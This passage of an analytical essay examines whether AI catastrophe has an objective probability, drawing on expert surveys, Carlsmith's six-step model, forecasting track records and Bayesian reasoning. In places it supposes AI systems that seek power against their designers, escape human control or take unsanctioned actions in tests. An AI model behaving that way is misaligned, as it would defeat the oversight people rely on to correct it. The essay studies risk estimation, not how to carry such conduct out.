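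So sensitivity doesn't make the probability of catastrophe stable, and modest changes in our assumptions about how developers and governments behave are likely to change it considerably.

### The date from which the chance runs

Because of path dependence, the chance of AI catastrophe must be specified with a starting date as well as a deadline. List and Pivato build this into their notation by labelling Pr with both a history and a time.

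The chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100 would depend on the starting date even if AI never became more or less dangerous. With a constant risk of 0.2% a year, the chance from the end of 2026 is 1 − 0.998⁷⁴, or 13.8%. If no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2060, the chance over the remaining forty years is 7.7%. Two people who give these different figures at the two dates agree about the annual risk. Freitas-Groff avoids part of this confusion by separating the risk over ten years, the risk over fifty years and the total risk from a single invention.

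It also matters whether early events have lasting effects. In Pólya's urn they do, but in the version that adds balls of both colours their effects fade. If institutions usually notice and correct mistakes with AI, a bad decision in 2026 might have little effect by 2100. They could not correct a first serious failure if it were permanent.

### Whether human choices carry weights

The critic's most serious argument is about unpredictability. Governments might regulate AI strictly or hardly at all, and perhaps nothing about the present world determines how probable each outcome is.

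Human choice alone can't remove a probability. Drivers, signallers and passengers all affect whether Hoefer's train is on time, and insurers rely on steady rates of car accidents, which also result from human choices. In these cases, many people make similar choices under similar conditions. By contrast, only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, the people running them know about one another's decisions, and conditions change within months. AI development therefore lacks a stable record, which makes the weights doubtful.

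A more radical claim is that people who are deliberating can't assign probabilities to their own options. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended it with an argument about bets. Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to release a model and says her credence that she will release it is 30%. She should then consider £30 a fair price for a bet that pays £100 if she releases it. But she can buy the bet and release the model, which guarantees her a gain of £70. Whether she buys the bet therefore depends on how much she wants the money and how much she wants to release the model, not on how likely she thinks the release is. So her betting price doesn't measure a credence, and Spohn and Levi conclude that she has none.

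In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments and suggested that deliberation leaves room for self-prediction. Bets may be a poor measure of this kind of belief, just as a thermometer that heats the water is a poor measure of its temperature. The chief executive may know that she has delayed nine of her last ten risky releases, and it would be odd if she had to ignore this when thinking about the next one.

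Spohn and Levi's claim, if correct, applies only to a person's credences about her own decision while she is making it. A journalist or a rival can still have a credence about that decision, and it may still have an objective chance. The argument matters more for forecasts by people with real power over the outcome. A president who says that there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe is partly predicting his own actions.

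Forecasts can also affect the choices they describe. Suppose that announcing a probability p of catastrophe leads people to take precautions, which change the chance to

0.30 − 0.40p.

Announcing a 30% chance of catastrophe would lower the chance to 18%, making the forecast wrong, but announcing 21.4% would produce a chance of 21.4%. If people react abruptly, there may be no figure that is correct once announced. For instance, if the announced figure is below 20%, they might do nothing, and the chance would stay at 40%. If it is 20% or higher, they might act decisively and cut the chance to 5%. Every announcement would then be wrong. So people's reactions to forecasts can make a correct public forecast impossible, even though each announcement would lead to a definite probability.

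### Whether catastrophe is robust or contingent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost every mental task) with methods like today's would cause human extinction. They don't claim to know how this would happen, but they think the outcome is easy to predict, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

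This is a claim of low contingency, but only within a limited range of histories. In Wong's terms, the modal range contains the histories in which somebody builds superintelligence with something like present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain in those histories because so many different routes lead to it. Among all the histories that could follow from today, they consider extinction avoidable, and they call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system. Their position has the same structure as Conway Morris's claim about humans and the origin of life.

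Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject the idea that the technology determines its own consequences. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but did so over decades, as people and organisations learned to use them. They expect institutions and policy to shape the results of AI in a similar way, including how much power people hand over to it. On their view, even the creation of very capable systems would leave many outcomes open. They also doubt that "building superintelligence" picks out a single decisive event, so they might not accept the condition on which the other argument rests. (They separately criticise numerical estimates of the risk.)

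Two people can disagree in this way and still give the same overall probability. One might think superintelligence has a 10% chance of being built by 2100, and that catastrophe is 95% likely if it is. Another might put the chance of its being built at 95% and the chance of catastrophe if it is at 10%. Both then give a 9.5% chance of catastrophe from superintelligence built by 2100. The first thinks nearly everything depends on whether anyone builds it, and so sees preventing that as the best way to reduce the risk. The second thinks much more depends on what people do afterwards, and would put more effort into monitoring, limits on what AI systems may do, and preparations for accidents.

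The chess comparison supports Yudkowsky and Soares less than it may seem to. We can predict that a chess program will beat a human because such programs have won a great many games against humans, which gives us a frequency as well as an explanation. We have no record of contests with a superintelligence, so their prediction has to rest on theoretical arguments that training produces goals its designers didn't intend, and that a system with such goals could defeat all opposition. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a similar problem, because the slow spread of electricity is weak evidence about a technology that could plan and act for itself.

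Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim has an advantage over a plain statement that the probability of catastrophe is, say, 50%, because it doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to build superintelligence. If the chance of extinction given superintelligence is close to 1, it stays close to 1 whether governments are likely or unlikely to forbid the technology, and even if there is no objective probability that they will.

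## Published estimates of AI catastrophe

People have published probabilities of AI catastrophe despite doubts about whether it has an objective chance. Several estimates from 2026 give a figure of 10%, but usually for different events.

### Where the 10% figures come from

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

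The median had doubled from 5% in the 2023 survey. The mean had risen much less, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023. The median probably exaggerates the change, because people favour round numbers. Across three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more. If a few in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The answers also varied widely, with 26% of researchers giving at least 25%. This question has no deadline, so surviving until 2100 wouldn't count against any of the answers.

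The Forecasting Research Institute, which organises forecasting surveys and tournaments, asked about a different event in May and June 2026. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how likely they thought it was that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

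| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest in charge would count here, but a permanent loss of control that killed nobody would not. The figures also don't give an overall probability without a probability for each scenario. The institute seemed to have published one when it reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a probability of 23%, but it corrected the wording after criticism. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could predict this while being nearly certain that the 23% would be wrong.

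Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of these a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, thresholds far short of extinction. The overall probability of catastrophe also depends on how the risks are related. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if they always occurred together, but 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, if they were independent.

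Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary of the article says "this decade" instead, which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction much higher, at about one half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He gave this estimate in a series of interviews whose makers admit that they didn't choose a representative sample.

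Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models have probably learned from much of the same writing, including reports of earlier surveys.

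### What such a number can mean

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said "nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are compatible if the 10% is his degree of belief, which he can have without knowing how to measure the objective chance.

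A credence can be wrong because it ignores evidence or conflicts with the person's other credences, as when someone gives extinction a probability of 10% by 2036 and 5% by 2100. The outcome is much weaker evidence that a credence was wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extinction can occur despite a low estimate, and that people can survive when survival seemed unlikely. Ten years of survival would favour a 1% estimate of extinction in that period over a 10% estimate by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.90). Extinction would favour the higher estimate by ten to one, but no one would be alive to compare them.

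Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. No single outcome can disprove a 10% chance of extinction or a 10% chance of rain tomorrow, but we can check a weather forecaster's figures over hundreds of days, which we can't do for extinction.

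An estimate may instead be an average over possible chances, as in Lewis's coin example. Someone who has 50% credence that the chance is 0.02 and 50% credence that it is 0.3 should report

(0.5 × 0.02) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.16.

The figure of 0.16 could be wrong because the weights are unreasonable, or because the person has overlooked a third hypothesis, supported by the evidence, that the chance is 0.7. If catastrophe has no objective chance, both of the person's hypotheses are false. In that case 0.16 might still be a sensible credence, but averaging the two chances would no longer justify it.

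Other estimates are conditional on a policy. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 risks without action, but for only 5 with pragmatic mitigations. Such an estimate is wrong if the policy would not have the effect the experts expect, and this is hard to discover because only one policy is carried out. The condition must also be clear. The University of Queensland describes the first set of figures as what to expect if nobody takes action, while MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes it as what to expect under current trajectories. These conditions differ because people are already taking some precautions.

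A number can also be the output of a stated model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an influential one in 2021, for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each given the ones before it:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI that can plan and act with advanced skills: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
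3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive: 40%.
4. Some of these systems seek power in very damaging ways: 65%.
5. This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Lowering each of the first five figures by ten percentage points reduces the product to 1.8%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 12%. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the answer can be wrong because a step has the wrong probability or because the model leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to kill on purpose.

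Sienicki and Sienicki write that a chain can also mislead by treating the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Killing the survivors would require a further mechanism, and extinction could also happen without a collapse. If AI had a 10% chance of causing a collapse, and a collapse had a 5% chance of leading to extinction, the chance of extinction by that route would be 0.5%. A model that used the 10% figure as the chance of extinction would overestimate that route by a factor of twenty and leave out any direct route.

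Finally, someone might say "between 1% and 30%" because their evidence doesn't favour any value in that range over the others. This is a range of credences, which differs from an imprecise chance in the world, like that of a sequence whose frequency never settles. The range is wrong if the evidence rules out part of it or supports values outside it. A range from 0 to 100% is hard to criticise in this way, but it gives no guidance. The spread of answers in a survey is different, because each respondent may have a precise credence and disagree with the others.

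### Whether the estimates are reliable enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. They think all three fail for AI.

Insurers use past cases to predict car accidents, but there is no suitable reference class for extinction from AI. Freitas-Groff's attempt to combine several classes gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Researchers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids, even though none has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones and work out how much dust would ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

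Estimates of AI catastrophe rest on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

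Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who predict different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she says 1% whenever the truth is lower, even if it is one in a million. They calculate that confidently identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

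This example makes the problem look harder than it is, because nearly all of its events are common ones, on which the two forecasters are equally good. Suppose we collected 2,000 events that the second forecaster put at 1%. Their true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, so about 10 of them should happen, compared with about 20 if her figures were right. If they were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing 10 or fewer. So overestimates of rare events are detectable with a few thousand suitable questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's other worry about track records is more serious. Someone who is good at predicting elections, or even rare accidents, may have no special skill at predicting what superhuman AI would do.

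They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 survey of researchers. Selection might explain much of this gap, but some of it may come from differences between the two questions.

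In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies to critics of its surveys that four differently worded questions got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% or 10%. This is a good answer to the charge that the result depends on the wording, but it doesn't address the people who never replied. In the latest survey, AI Impacts tried to reach nearly 20,000 people, and about 760 of them gave 10% or more. Without some assumption about those who didn't reply, the share of the whole group who would give at least 10% could be anything from about 4% to 96%.

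Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it should choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that, given the uncertainty, the policies should also help if the risk is high. The reader added that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This is a political principle, though, and people who fear catastrophe can reply that unrestricted development also imposes a risk on others without their consent.

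The researchers don't derive a policy directly from a probability. Half of them gave catastrophe a probability of at least 10%, but Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI progress were faster, and another 34% if it were slower. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

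None of this shows that AI catastrophe has no objective probability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities and say their objection to the estimates is empirical, so better evidence could in principle answer it.

### Rival theories that fit the same evidence

A more radical argument is that even a perfect reasoner couldn't settle on one number. In this argument, a probability is "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same value after accounting for the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits lead everyone towards the same figure. Probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are non-canonical, according to this argument.

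The reasoning uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Suppose there are two theories. Under the first, advanced AI tends to escape control, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Under the second, institutions tend to correct problems in time, and the chance is 1%. Anna starts with 80% credence in the first theory and Ben with 20%. Anna's estimate of catastrophe is (0.8 × 0.40) + (0.2 × 0.01), or 32.2%, and Ben's is 8.8%.

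If both theories predict the events of the next ten years equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and Anna and Ben will disagree as much at the end as they did at the start. If the second theory instead made each year's events twice as probable as the first did, the ratio after ten years would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and Anna's estimate would fall to about 1.2% and Ben's to about 1.0%. Evidence can outweigh different starting points only if it distinguishes between the theories. Myrvold emphasises that a roulette wheel can make different credences converge even without such evidence, but no similar process applies to Anna and Ben.

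People with rival views of AI can each fit the same event to their view. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by AI systems, with claimed advances in many fields. Someone who expects AI to surpass human control soon will find this alarming. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that many of the results are correct, but argues that they don't show that AI can invent new theories or keep improving itself without people. If an AI system finds thousands of software flaws, one person may even raise their estimate of catastrophe because the system could be used as a weapon, while another lowers theirs because the flaws can now be repaired.

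People who follow the same rule for assigning initial credences can still start with very different ones. One popular rule favors simpler theories by halving a theory's initial credence for each extra binary digit that a computer program needs to express it. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so a theory that takes ten more digits to express in one language than in another gets 1,024 times less initial credence there. This effect is limited because a program of fixed length can translate any language into any other, so the argument doesn't imply that all probability estimates are equally good.

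Defining the event is a separate problem for estimates of permanent loss of control. People might always recover control later, so any test that classifies a loss as permanent or temporary after a finite time will misclassify some possible futures, and people with different theories may prefer different tests. The problem hardly affects estimates of extinction by 2100, which will either have happened by then or not.

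Critics can reply that people can recognise a danger without having seen past cases of it. Suppose aliens live on a planet that no meteor has ever hit, and they see one the size of the Moon heading for them. They could use physics to conclude that they are in danger. Likewise, we could judge the danger from AI using what we already know about algorithms, economics and politics. With unlimited time and computing power, an ideal reasoner might even simulate a million civilisations, atom by atom, and count how many survive building superintelligence.

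Defenders of the argument can reply that the aliens' event is unprecedented but has a familiar mechanism, since gravity works the same way elsewhere, while the mechanism in the AI case is disputed. More computing power wouldn't supply the missing evidence, because a reasoner who doesn't know which theory is true doesn't know which world to simulate. Even with a perfect simulation, people would still have to decide which final states count as catastrophes.

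This reply is correct but limited, because it concedes that one theory may be true and the others false. If Anna's first theory is true, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, even if Ben can't discover this. They are like two people who have a coin from a drawer of mixed coins and no way to toss it. The argument shows only that nobody can yet know the chance, if the theories really do fit the evidence equally well. It doesn't show that a chance exists, since it would fit just as well with a world in which there is none.

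That condition is doubtful. The claim that AI tends to escape control is too vague to imply any particular probability for the events of one year. More specific versions would predict, for instance, how often agents take unsanctioned action in tests and whether the rate falls as developers train against it. If one version gave the observed results a probability of 60% and another gave them 20%, the odds of the first relative to the second would triple. Evidence may fail to favor either of two rival theories because their supporters keep them vague or adjust them after each surprise, not because no evidence could distinguish them. The argument allows for a remedy. If the two sides agree beforehand on an observable event that would come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates, the evidence can start to bring those estimates closer together.

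### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing an estimate can also change the chance it describes. If governments react abruptly, every figure a forecaster could announce may be wrong. For example, suppose the chance is 30% if governments do nothing, and they take measures that cut it to 5% only if she announces 20% or more. Any figure of 20% or more is then too high, and any lower figure is too low.

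Even then, a second forecaster who waits to see how governments react and keeps the estimate secret could get the resulting chance exactly right. The first forecaster could also avoid the problem by announcing that the chance is 30% without the measures and 5% with them, since both figures remain correct whatever governments do next.

Forecasts that prompt preventive measures distort track records. If a forecaster announces a 30% chance of catastrophe, people take measures to prevent it, and no catastrophe occurs, the forecaster may look like an alarmist, even if 30% would have been right if nobody had acted on the forecast.

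Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk because there is no natural baseline in which people develop AI but do nothing about safety. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that do what they are told. The reader's conclusion goes too far, because a government choosing between two policies needs to compare them with each other, and neither has to be a world without precautions.

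### Uses that survive

People can compare policies even when they disagree greatly about the level of risk. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of catastrophe by a quarter on either of Anna and Ben's theories, from 40% to 30% or from 1% to 0.75%. They can agree that the measure helps without agreeing on which theory is true. They may still disagree about whether it is worth its downsides, because it removes ten percentage points of risk on one theory and a quarter of a point on the other. This disagreement hardly matters for measures with small downsides, but it matters a great deal for a ban on building the most advanced systems, where Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts have the most force.

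Estimates of a policy's effect are more useful when they give its size as well as its direction. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5 with mitigations, but a risk dropping from 11% to 9% would change that count as much as one dropping from 50% to 1%.

Forecasts of precursors, the smaller events that might come before a catastrophe, are useful because people can score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert, asked in late 2025, expected the best AI system to reach 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. AI did better on such benchmarks than most of the forecasters had expected. This suggests that their forecasts of AI progress tend to be too low, but we can't infer from it whether their estimates of catastrophe are also too low.

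The institute's 2026 panel also estimated the probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. One way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, the expert's penalty is 0.38², or 0.14, and the member of the public's is 0.65², or 0.42. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.38 and 0.12. It would take a few hundred such questions to begin to show which group has better judgement about AI's effects.

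Precise questions are easier to score but may leave out something important. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave a 96% chance of human-machine parity by 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exam results, which they think reveal little about what AI can do in practice.

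A forecaster can also say in advance how far a precursor would move her estimate of catastrophe. Take the person who gives equal credence to chances of 0.02 and 0.3, and so reports 16%. Suppose she thinks a serious escape by an AI system within two years has a probability of 60% if the higher chance is correct and 20% if the lower one is. If the escape happens, her credence in the higher chance should rise to

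(0.5 × 0.6)/((0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.2)) = 0.75,

and her estimate of catastrophe to (0.75 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 0.02), or 23%. If two years pass without one, her estimate should fall to about 11%. She expects an escape with probability 40%, and the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the 16% she reports today.

Someone else might also report 16%, but because he is sure that the chance is exactly 0.16, so an escape would not change his estimate. Their published numbers are identical, and readers can tell only from their answers about the escape that she is unsure how dangerous AI is while he thinks he already knows.
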